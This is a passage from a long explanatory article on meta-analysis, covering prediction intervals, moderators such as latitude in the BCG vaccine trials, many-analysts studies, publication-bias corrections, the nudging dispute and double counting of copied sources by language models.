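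B could easily be such a case. In *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) suggest a simple check for meta-analyses with an I² of zero, which is to recalculate as if the true I² were 20%. B's τ becomes 0.125 and its prediction interval widens from [0.04, 0.56] to [−0.14, 0.74]. The same check on A gives [0.21, 0.39]. With a little undetected heterogeneity, A would still show a consistent benefit, but B would not, because its interval would include zero.

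Whether a prediction interval includes zero can also depend on the method used to calculate it. Mátrai and colleagues re-analysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine, which lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by an average of 3.57 points more than placebo. The interval from Nagashima and colleagues' method ran from −8.1 to 0.94, and those based on the t distribution also included zero, but an interval that used 1.96 as the multiplier did not.

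Mátrai and colleagues advise against calculating a prediction interval for fewer than 15 studies, or for fewer than 30 when I² is below 50%. Siemens and colleagues accept five studies if the question is narrow and the studies are large and similar, and otherwise prefer at least ten. Under the stricter rule, all four invented literatures, and most real ones, would have only a confidence interval. That could be worse for the reader, since C's confidence interval does not show the variation at all. For a handful of trials, listing the individual results may be best, and Higgins and colleagues recommend considering this when there are only two to four.

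Newer methods solve part of the problem. The method in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) repeatedly draws a plausible value of τ², then a plausible average given that value, then a new true effect. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, report that their intervals typically reach 95% coverage with more than three studies, and can be lopsided when the estimates are. But this coverage is an average over repeated meta-analyses. A tolerance interval gives a stronger guarantee, covering at least 95% of the true effects with a stated level of confidence, such as 95%, but it is wider. If we treat C's six estimates as the true effects, the tolerance interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.4, which is hardly any use to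 a patient.

### Harm that no trial has found

C's prediction interval extends to −0.37, and by the same calculation about 15% of settings should have an effect below zero. But none of C's six trials found harm, and the lowest estimate was exactly zero. The predicted harm comes from assuming that true effects follow a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, part of which has to lie below zero when the average is 0.30 and τ is 0.24.

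C's estimates don't look very bell-shaped. Three lie between 0.45 and 0.60, three between 0 and 0.15, and none near the average. The treatment may work well for one kind of patient and hardly at all for another, without harming either. But six trials are too few to test this, and Siemens and colleagues consider tests for normality uninformative in general. They instead recommend checking, as the statistician Michael Borenstein suggests, that some studies show evidence of benefit and others of harm when the prediction interval includes both. C fails this check because none of its estimates shows harm. A model could fairly report that the benefit varied from none to large, and add that the interval doesn't rule out harm in some settings.

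The assumption had little effect on average coverage when Mátrai and colleagues repeated their simulations with skewed and two-peaked distributions of true effects. But their results are about the interval as a whole. They give little reason to trust a prediction that a small share of effects are harmful, because that share depends on the shape of one tail.

Bias counts towards τ, so a prediction interval may be wide only because some trials were badly run, even if the treatment works equally well everywhere. If most of the biases are in the same direction, the whole interval is also shifted in that direction.

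### How often the interval changes a conclusion

Prediction intervals are still uncommon in published reviews. Seehra, Stonehouse-Smith and Pandis (2021), in *Prediction intervals reporting in orthodontic meta-analyses*, found them in 23 of 121 meta-analyses, and 17 of those 23 did not discuss what the interval meant. Seehra and colleagues then calculated the missing intervals where they could. Of 66 meta-analyses with a significant average effect, 60 had a prediction interval that included the null value.

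IntHout and colleagues calculated prediction intervals for 479 Cochrane meta-analyses that had a statistically significant average effect and an I² above zero. The interval included zero in 72% of them, and in 20% it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. It included zero in only 28% of the meta-analyses with an I² below 30%, compared with 98% of those with an I² above 60%.

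Mátrai and colleagues attribute these high percentages to the small number of studies, since intervals from few studies are usually too wide. The typical meta-analysis in the collection IntHout and colleagues drew on had only four studies. This is probably part of the explanation, but intervals based on more than six studies included zero about as often (74%) as those based on six or fewer (69%). There was also better evidence for including zero in the larger meta-analyses. When their interval included zero, about three-quarters had at least one study with a result in the opposite direction, compared with about one in six of the smaller ones.

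A prediction interval that includes zero means only that the data do not rule out a setting where the treatment fails. In C, the expected effect in a new setting is still 0.30, and about 85% of settings should have some benefit. Seehra and colleagues over-interpret such intervals when they conclude that no difference is expected in similar settings.

If a review leaves out the prediction interval, a model with a calculator could often work it out from the average, its confidence interval, τ² and the number of studies, as Seehra and colleagues did for 72 meta-analyses. In the rehabilitation review, the confidence interval is 5.83 points wide, and dividing that by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of 1.49. Adding the square of the standard error to τ², which is 34.3, and taking the square root gives 6.04. With 22 studies the multiplier is 2.08, so the prediction interval extends 12.57 points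 either side of the average of −7.39, which matches the published interval to within a hundredth of a point. For risk ratios and odds ratios, the calculation has to use logarithms.

The model would also need the multiplier the reviewers used for the confidence interval, because some use 1.96 and others use a value from the t distribution. In a worked example with seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps, IntHout and colleagues seem to have used the wrong one, dividing by 1.96 when their confidence interval was based on 2.45. Their prediction interval came out slightly too wide, at −1.60 to 0.58 instead of about −1.55 to 0.53.

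## When differences can be explained, and when experts still disagree

τ measures how far true effects spread, but it gives no hint of where a treatment works and where it doesn't. To find that out, meta-analysts look for a moderator, a feature of the studies that explains why their effects differ. The usual teaching example is the set of 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, whose I² exceeds 90%. On average, vaccinated people had about half the risk of tuberculosis that unvaccinated people had. But the risk ratio ranged from 0.20 to 1.56. The largest trial, with about 177,000 people near Madras in India, found a ratio of 1.01, which is no protection at all. A British trial with 26,000 people found 0.24.

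### Comparing groups of trials

The Madras trial took place 13 degrees from the equator and the British one at 52 degrees, so latitude is an obvious possible explanation. A subgroup analysis divides the studies by a feature like this, pools each group, and tests whether the averages differ. The metafor project's *Berkey et al. (1995)*, a worked example for a free statistics program, gives the latitude of every trial. No trial took place between 33 and 42 degrees, so we can divide them there. Pooling each group with a random-effects model that assumes the same τ in both gives these results.

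| Distance from the equator | Trials | Range of risk ratios | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 degrees or more | 6 | 0.20 to 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| 33 degrees or less | 7 | 0.20 to 1.56 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 1.02 |

We compare the groups using logarithms, which average −1.20 and −0.28, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.15. The difference is 0.92, and its standard error is √(0.18² + 0.15²) = 0.23, so the groups differ by about four standard errors. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance, although the test slightly overstates the evidence for latitude because we chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

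People often skip this comparison and look only at which groups are significant. *Conducting Meta-Analyses in R with the metafor Package* (Viechtbauer, 2010) groups the same trials by how investigators decided who got the vaccine. The pooled risk ratio was 0.38 in the seven trials that assigned people at random, 0.60 in the two that alternated between vaccine and no vaccine, and 0.65 in the four that used some other systematic scheme. Only the first is significant, but the test for a difference between the three groups gave a p-value of 0.41. Concluding that the vaccine worked only in randomised trials would be vote counting again, with groups in place of studies. A language model that retrieves "significant in men but not in women" needs to look for a test of the difference between men and women before it reports that they differ.

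### Fitting a line

Dividing the trials at a cut-off treats 13 degrees and 33 degrees as the same. Meta-regression uses each trial's actual latitude:

$$\log RR_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the latitude of trial $i$, $e_i$ is its sampling error, and $u_i$ is the real difference that latitude doesn't explain, with variance τ². The software first estimates this remaining τ², then fits the line, weighting the trials as the random-effects model does. In Viechtbauer's analysis, each degree from the equator lowers the risk ratio by about 3%. The predicted ratio is 0.96 at 10 degrees (slightly closer to the equator than any of the trials), 0.54 at 30 degrees and 0.30 at 50 degrees.

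The share of heterogeneity that a moderator explains is the proportional fall in τ²:

$$R^2 = \frac{\tau^2_{\text{before}} - \tau^2_{\text{after}}}{\tau^2_{\text{before}}}$$

The metafor project's example reproduces a 1995 analysis in which adding latitude cut τ² from 0.268 to 0.157, a fall of 41%. Wilson, Fineberg and Colditz (1995), in *Geographic latitude and the efficacy of bacillus calmette-guérin vaccine*, also report 41%. Viechtbauer calculated the sampling variances differently and used another estimator, which gave a τ² of 0.313 before any moderator was added. Latitude and year of publication together reduced it to 0.111, a fall of 65%. If we rerun that analysis with latitude alone, τ² falls by 76%, to 0.076. Adding year lowered the percentage explained because year had almost no effect and the software estimates τ² afresh for each model. With 13 trials, a language model could fairly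 report that latitude explains much of the variation, but the exact percentage means little.

Latitude also leaves a good deal of the variation unexplained. At 42 degrees, roughly the latitude of Chicago, the metafor project's example predicts an average risk ratio of 0.42, with a prediction interval from 0.18 to 1.02.

### How moderators mislead

Any effect of latitude on the vaccine must be indirect. Viechtbauer mentions one possible mechanism: harmless relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium are more abundant near the equator and may already protect people there, leaving less for the vaccine to add. But Wilson and colleagues point out that many factors vary with latitude and could affect the result. Within a trial, investigators assign the vaccine at random, which makes the two groups alike apart from chance. Nobody randomly assigns trials to latitudes, so a comparison between trials is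 observational even if every trial was randomised.

A pattern across trials may not hold for individual people. Trials with older patients may find smaller effects because the hospitals that treat them differ in other ways, not because older patients benefit less. Comparing older and younger patients within the same trials is a better test.

When there are few studies, a moderator can also seem to explain their differences by chance. Viechtbauer replaced the moderator with random numbers 10,000 times and tested whether they "explained" the BCG results. They came out significant about 9% of the time instead of 5%. An adjustment for the uncertainty in τ² brought this down to 6%. A reviewer who tries ten irrelevant features, each with a 9% false alarm rate, has about a 61% chance of finding at least one significant moderator if the tests are independent.

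It is even easier to be fooled with six trials. In invented literature C, three trials have high estimates and three have low ones. There are 20 ways to choose three trials out of six, and two of them separate the high results from the low ones perfectly. An irrelevant feature that three trials share, such as taking place in a large city, therefore has a one in ten chance of fitting perfectly. A language model can supply a plausible explanation for almost any such split, so before repeating one it should check whether the reviewers named the moderator in advance and how many others they tried.

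### Variation as a finding

Some critics think that heterogeneity makes a meta-analysis meaningless. *Re-evaluating Heterogeneity in Evidence Synthesis* (Elliott-Graves, 2025) discusses the ecologist Robert Whittaker, who called meta-analyses of species richness and productivity (whether places with more species produce more plant matter) "mega-mistakes". Researchers usually measure productivity in grassland by comparing plant matter above and below ground, but in forests they measure only what is above ground, because they would otherwise have to uproot the trees. Whittaker argued that a difference between grassland and forest could come from the different measurements.

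Elliott-Graves, a philosopher of science, replies that the harm depends on what the meta-analysis is for. Unexpected heterogeneity undermines a meta-analysis when researchers treat trials as repeats of one experiment to become more certain that a drug works. For example, pooling a low dose that does nothing with a high dose that works but causes side effects gives an average that describes neither dose. But researchers who want to know where a generalisation holds need the variation between trials.

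Her best example is the enemy release hypothesis, the idea that plants thrive in new territory because they left behind the animals that eat them. Studies had contradicted each other for years. A 2006 meta-analysis of 63 field experiments found that native herbivores reduced the abundance of alien plants by 28%, while alien herbivores increased it by 65%. Native vertebrates also did three to five times as much damage to alien plants as native invertebrates. The reviewers attributed this difference to diet. Specialists leave unfamiliar plants alone, so enemy release works, but generalists eat almost anything. If the reviewers had excluded insects or vertebrates to make the studies more alike, they would have missed this difference.

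This is a convincing case that variation can be informative, but the reviewers found the explanation by searching results they had already seen, which is also how people find false moderators. Elliott-Graves suggests that medical researchers look for similar clusters by age, sex or other illnesses, and notes that software can rearrange the data in seconds. That speed makes it easy to try dozens of groupings. A cluster found this way is a good reason to run a new study, and a model should describe it as a possible explanation until someone does.

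### One data set, many answers

A standard error leaves out the uncertainty from the choices researchers make in analysing the data, such as which cases to exclude and what to adjust for. To see how much these choices matter, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 footballers and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive relationship and nine did not. The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of their analyses explained little of the variation.

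The 20–9 split makes the teams look more divided than they were. One of the nine estimated 1.21, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.46, and one of the twenty estimated 1.25, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.49. Of the 29 estimates, 24 fell between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest had an interval from 0.11 to 78.66. But some teams were far too confident. One gave an interval from 1.20 to 1.21 and another from 1.70 to 1.72, and neither had accounted for the same players and referees appearing many times in the data.

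On the logarithmic scale, the middle half of the estimates implies a standard deviation between teams of about 0.10, close to a typical team's standard error. If sampling error and the variation between teams are independent, an interval that allows for both would be roughly 40% wider than one based on the standard error alone. Q and I² don't apply here because they assume that each estimate comes from a separate sample.

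Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger experiment in which 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of these teams, 71 produced numerical results, from a total of 1,253 statistical models. The estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Slightly more than half were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common analytical decisions, but those they could identify as important explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates.

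Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, since the data included six measures of policy support (on jobs, pensions and health care, for example) and two of immigration. He adds that most estimates were close to zero and that much of the variation was between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right. Published studies often start from vague questions, which let analysts test different hypotheses, but the teams' results are weak evidence that researchers would disagree as much about a precise question.

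Analytical choices matter in other fields too. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes an experiment in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans and no two prepared the data the same way. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* draws on 86 published studies from the social sciences and concludes that differences in study design and differences in analysis each add at least as much uncertainty as sampling error. Differences between populations added less, but Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua reply in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that any such conclusion depends on which populations researchers sampled.

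Differences in analytical choices between the studies in a meta-analysis contribute to τ. But if every study relies on the same questionable choice, the results may agree closely and no statistic will reveal the problem.

AI agents have made these experiments cheap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about financial markets, at a cost of $1,558. The agents disagreed much as human teams do, but considered a narrower set of methods. For one hypothesis, about trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their results converged, largely because they copied those reports. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that changing the underlying model or its assigned persona shifted the results, even among analyses that an AI judge had approved.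 A model could therefore show a reader how much a conclusion depends on the analysis, but the range of results would partly depend on which model ran the analyses.

### Asking the experts

Finding out whether experts disagree requires asking them or reading what they have written. Breznau and colleagues asked each team what it concluded. Some teams gave separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it. The share of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so researchers with similar results often interpreted them differently.

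Most surveys of experts cover a whole field. In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked 10,257 earth scientists whether human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures, and 3,146 replied. Of those, 82% said yes, compared with 75 of the 77 climate specialists who published mainly on climate change. The result depends on who counts as an expert, and 77 is a small group. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, and a small change in the question can change the result. Scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet may still disagree about how fast.

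The alternative is to classify the positions that researchers take in print. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans cause global warming, and 97% of the rest agreed that they do. This method avoids low response rates, but readers have to decide how to interpret the papers that take no position, since few authors restate what their field takes for granted. The method also counts researchers who publish a lot many times, journals may reject unpopular views, and old papers may state views their authors no longer hold.

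### Two separate questions

Even a good survey measures only what experts think, and experts may disagree about trials whose results are consistent. In 1998 Cochrane reviewers pooled small trials of albumin, a blood protein that doctors give to critically ill patients, and found more deaths among those who received it. The results were consistent (I² was 0% for deaths in the 24 albumin trials mentioned earlier), but many intensive care doctors rejected the conclusion because they distrusted the trials. In 2004 a trial of nearly 7,000 patients found almost identical death rates with albumin and with salt water.

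Sometimes the trials agree with one another, and so do the experts. Four large trials compared intensive with moderate doses of statins, which lower cholesterol, in people with heart disease. Intensive treatment reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 11% to 20%, with no detectable heterogeneity, and American and European guidelines recommend it.

A model would need effect sizes and standard errors to determine a question's row in the table below, and surveys or published positions to determine its column.

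| | Experts largely agree | Experts are divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Low heterogeneity** | Intensive statin treatment for heart disease: similar benefits in four large trials | Albumin for critically ill patients, around 1998: consistent trials, but doctors disputed whether to trust them |
| **High heterogeneity** | BCG vaccine: researchers accept that protection varies with location, though the mechanism is less certain | Species richness and productivity: ecologists dispute whether the variation is real or comes from the measurements |

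## When agreement misleads: publication bias and copied sources

Every statistic so far starts from the results a reader can find. Publication bias leaves dull results unpublished, which can make the published ones agree more closely than they should. Antidepressants are a well-documented case. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the records of 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that presented the result as positive. Someone counting votes in the journals would have found 48 successes in 51 trials.

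### A useless treatment with unanimous support

Suppose a treatment does nothing, every trial has a standard error of 0.2, and journals publish a result only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Only estimates above 0.39 get through, which is one trial in 40. These results are the upper tail of a normal distribution, and their average is

$$0.2 \times \frac{\phi(1.96)}{1 - \Phi(1.96)} = 0.2 \times 2.34 = 0.47$$

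where φ(1.96) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1.96 and 1 − Φ(1.96) is the area beyond it. The standard deviation of the published estimates is about 0.07, roughly a third of what sampling error alone would give.

If about 800 trials produced twenty such publications, the pooled estimate would be 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.56. All twenty results would be significant. Q would average about 2.2, compared with the 19 expected from chance alone, so I² and the estimated τ would both be zero, and the prediction interval would add nothing to the confidence interval. A model that calculated these correctly would report a consistent, moderate benefit.

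The only clue is that the results agree too well. If 20 studies were reported honestly, Q would be 2.2 or less about once in a million times. Reviewers can easily miss this because I² is zero whether Q is slightly or far below its expected value, but a model with a calculator could check for it.

Selection can also conceal real heterogeneity. If the treatment helped in some places and harmed in others, with an average effect of zero and a τ of 0.2, the published estimates would still have a standard deviation of only about 0.11. I² would again usually be zero, although its true value across all the trials is 50%.

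### Comparing small studies with large ones

Most checks for missing studies rely on differences in study size. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Without bias, the large studies cluster near the average and the small ones scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If non-significant results are missing, one side of the wide end is empty.

Matthias Egger and colleagues turned this into a test in 1997. It takes the estimates and standard errors and fits a line, giving precise studies more weight:

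$$Y_i = b_0 + b_1 \times SE_i$$

The test returns the slope, $b_1$, and a p-value for whether it differs from zero. In the extreme case, published estimates average 2.34 standard errors whatever the size of the trial. Trials with a standard error of 0.1 then average 0.23 and those with 0.2 average 0.47, so the slope is 2.34. But if every trial has the same standard error, as in the original example, the slope can't be estimated. The test also often misses bias when there are few studies, and Cochrane advises using it only when there are at least ten.

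The precision-effect test (PET) uses the same line to correct the estimate. The corrected estimate is $b_0$, the predicted result of a study so large that its standard error is zero. In the extreme case, $b_0$ is zero, which is the right answer. PEESE, a variant, replaces the standard error with its square. When a treatment works, large trials are significant anyway, so selection inflates mainly the small ones, and a curve fits better than a straight line. PEESE does worse than PET when the treatment has no effect. With equal numbers of published trials at standard errors of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the ordinary pooled estimate would be about 0.17 and PEESE would reduce it only to 0.12. Analysts therefore combine the two in PET-PEESE, which *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* describes as using the PEESE estimate if PET finds a significant effect (at a lenient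 10% level) and the PET estimate otherwise.

Trim-and-fill, which Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie published in 2000, removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side of the funnel until the funnel is symmetrical. It then puts them back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side, and returns the number of invented studies and a new average. When the studies are equally precise, the new average equals the average of the studies left after trimming. In the extreme case, it can't be lower than the lowest published estimate, 0.39.

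All these methods can misclassify real differences as bias. Suppose researchers run small trials where they expect a large effect and large trials where they expect a small one. They guess so well that every true effect is three times its trial's standard error, which gives each trial about 85% power. The treatment works in every trial and journals publish every result, but the slope is 3, steeper than in the extreme case, and PET estimates an effect of zero.

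Some effect sizes produce a slope for mathematical reasons. For example, the standard error of a correlation gets smaller as the correlation gets larger, whether or not anyone withheld a study. Wu and colleagues found that meta-analyses of correlations frequently use tests that depend on this standard error, and they recommend converting the correlations to Fisher's z scale or using sample size instead of the standard error.

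### Modelling the missing studies

A selection model uses the same estimates and standard errors but explicitly describes how results get published. The simplest common version estimates the average effect, τ and the probability that a non-significant result is published, relative to a significant positive one. Suppose 40 equally precise studies have appeared, 30 of them significant with an average of 0.50 and 10 non-significant with an average of 0.10. The plain average is 0.40. If significant results are five times as likely to appear, the 10 non-significant studies represent 50, and the corrected average is (30 × 0.50 + 50 × 0.10)/80 = 0.25. The model estimates that ratio of five by comparing the number of results on each side of the significance cut-off with the number a normal distribution of true effects would produce. When no non-significant study has appeared, as in the extreme case,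 the model must rely on the shape of the tail alone, and quite different averages can produce similar tails.

P-curve uses only significant results. If a treatment has no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so 20% of them should be below 0.01. If it has an effect that each study had 80% power to detect, about 74% should be. The method tests whether the studies contain a real effect and estimates its size. It would do well on the extreme case, because the p-values would be evenly spread. But when true effects vary, the significant studies come disproportionately from places where the treatment works best, so their average effect is higher than the average across all studies.

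Methods of correcting for publication bias often give different answers, and Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* that researchers can then choose the one that leads to the outcome they want. They instead average across the methods by fitting many models, with and without an average effect, heterogeneity and publication bias. The bias models include PET, PEESE and several selection models. Models that predicted the data better get more weight. The analysis produces an averaged estimate, a credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval), and Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without an effect predicted the data.

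| Method | Main assumption | How real variation can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Egger's test | Without bias, study size and effect are unrelated | Signals bias when large trials study weaker effects |
| Trim-and-fill | The most extreme results on one side are missing | Invents studies to balance a real group of strong effects |
| PET-PEESE | A line or curve describes the bias at every study size | Removes real effects along with the bias |
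| Selection model | True effects are normally distributed, and publication depends on the p-value | Treats a gap between two real groups of effects as missing studies |
| P-curve | The p-values come from honest analyses of one effect | Overstates the average across all studies |
| Robust Bayesian averaging | At least one of its models is roughly right | Goes wrong when its best-fitting models share an error |

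### How well the corrections work

Simulations show when each method fails, because the researcher knows the true effect. In 2019 Evan Carter and colleagues published the best-known comparison for psychology. They varied the true effect, the heterogeneity, the number of studies, the strength of publication bias and the amount of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses until one is significant. No method did well under all conditions. Trim-and-fill left estimates too high when publication bias was strong, and p-curve overestimated the average when true effects varied. Carter and colleagues advised reviewers to work out which conditions are plausible in their field and check which methods perform acceptably under those conditions.

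Even that advice depends on realistic simulations. Replication Index's blog post *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) argues that Carter and colleagues simulated larger samples than many psychologists use. With the larger samples, p-hacking lowered the corrected estimates by about 0.1 to 0.2. With small samples, PET estimated a true effect of 0.2 as −0.4. When every study is small, PET's regression line must extend far beyond the data to reach a standard error of zero, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate.

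People who invent a correction for publication bias usually also design the simulations that test it. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a shared, growing collection of simulations so that every method is tested under the same conditions. That would make comparisons fairer, but nobody would know which simulated condition resembles the literature being corrected.

A different test compares corrected estimates with new studies that publication bias can't affect. In a 2020 paper, Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson compared meta-analyses of 15 effects in psychology with large replications of the same effects, run across many laboratories and usually with a plan registered in advance. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were about three times as large as those in the replications. Trim-and-fill, a selection model and PET-PEESE all failed to eliminate the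 difference, and the researchers concluded that the corrections don't work well enough.

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reply that this conclusion assumes the gap comes from bias. They tried the most severe correction possible, which discards every significant positive result and pools the rest. In the example with 40 studies, this would give 0.10. The method overcorrects by design, because if a treatment's true effect were 0.30, the non-significant trials with a standard error of 0.2 would average only 0.19. Across the 13 meta-analyses where they could use it, the average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in eight of them the corrected estimate was still larger than the replication result.

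Real variation may explain part of what remains. In a typical meta-analysis, about 20% of the true effects were no larger than the replication's result. Two members of the team had once repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and found an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. After they removed several minor differences in method, they found 0.71. The worst-case analysis assumes that bias acts only through significance, but poor methods, such as unblinded ratings, would inflate non-significant results too. Effects that were larger in the meta-analyses also tended to be larger in the replications (a correlation of 0.72), so a model could reasonably trust the ranking of such effects more than their sizes.

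Newer comparisons show similar results. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) returns to antidepressants, for which researchers have recovered many unpublished trials. The average effect was 0.36 in the published trials and 0.19 in the recovered ones. A new correction, fitted to the published trials alone, gave an estimate between those two numbers, and its interval included 0.248, the benchmark for all trials. This is encouraging, but an ordinary random-effects analysis of the same complete set gives 0.285, so the benchmark itself depends somewhat on the method. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), the uncorrected average is a loss of 0.14 standard deviations, and a selection model changed that estimate much less than PEESE did.

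Methods of correcting for publication bias give different results, so a single corrected estimate can be as misleading as an uncorrected one. In 2016 Blakeley McShane and colleagues advised using selection models mainly to see how much the estimate changes under different assumptions, and *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) repeats the advice. A language model that retrieves a corrected estimate should report which method produced it and include the uncorrected estimate.

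### The dispute over nudging

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding anything or changing prices much, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. In a meta-analysis published in early 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43. They reported moderate publication bias, and their sensitivity analysis put the average as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe. They still described nudging as effective and widely applicable.

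Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the data with robust Bayesian meta-analysis in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They pointed out that the slope in Egger's test was 2.10, close to the 2.34 of our extreme case. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals for the corrected ones.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise result per study |
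|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

A model could easily misread "no evidence for nudging" in the title as "nudges don't work", which would be wrong, particularly about defaults. For nudges overall, the Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a non-zero one. When the analysis used only the most precise result from each study, the data favoured an effect by about three to one. There was real evidence that the average is zero only for information and assistance nudges.

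In another reply, Barnabás Szászi and colleagues used a selection model and got an average effect of −0.01, with a standard error of 0.02, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging?* quotes a third reply, by Jonathan Bakdash and Laura Marusich, which concluded that nudges have "more limited than general effectiveness".

Data Colada, a blog by the inventors of p-curve, objected to both sides in "Meaningless Means", arguing that the nudges were too different for any average to be informative. Maier and colleagues addressed this criticism in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, and noted that the question of heterogeneity had come up as soon as the commentaries appeared. Their original letter had already reported heterogeneity in every category and domain except finance, and said that some nudges might work even if the average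 effect is zero.

The objection is strong. As with invented literature C, a bell-shaped distribution implies harm that may not exist. If the average effect were near zero, about half of all nudges would backfire. It is more plausible that many nudges have almost no effect and a few have a large one.

Complete records offer a better check. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 trials run by two American nudge units, published or not, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The nudge units' average was clearly above zero, but only about a sixth of the published one. The two sets of trials tested somewhat different nudges, so publication bias doesn't explain the whole difference.

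The choice of method may still affect the results from the original data. Many studies contributed several effects that were not independent. Maier and colleagues had to either treat them as independent or keep one effect per study, because no available computation could handle both the dependence and selective publication. *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis* has since extended the method to such data. The dispute has also spread to climate-related behaviour. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about attempts to change that behaviour without payment.

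### One study, many documents

Copying also makes a literature look consistent. One trial can produce a main paper, several follow-up papers, a press release and hundreds of news stories, and a language model may retrieve ten of these for one question. In invented literature B, one trial found 0.50 with a standard error of 0.25, so its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99. If ten documents report that result and a model pools them as ten trials, the interval shrinks to 0.35–0.65 and I² is zero, although nobody has collected any new data.

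The correction depends on how much of their error the sources share. If n equally precise sources have errors with correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of their average is SE²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Independent sources would have a variance of SE²/n, so the n sources are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, trace this formula to the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.9 count as 10/9.1, or about 1.1.

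| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 sources | Value of unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation between sources' errors (ρ) limits how much evidence additional sources can provide. When ρ is 0.1, a thousand sources provide slightly less evidence than ten independent ones. Similar wording is a poor guide to ρ. Ten news stories about one trial all share its sampling error, however differently the journalists write. Two independent trials may describe their methods in identical words without sharing any sampling error.

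*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) looked for near-copies in 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to another outlet. Most of the copies the researchers checked came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Their text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. The true share of copied news is therefore probably higher, and it may rise as more outlets use AI to rewrite stories.

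### Whether models discount repetition

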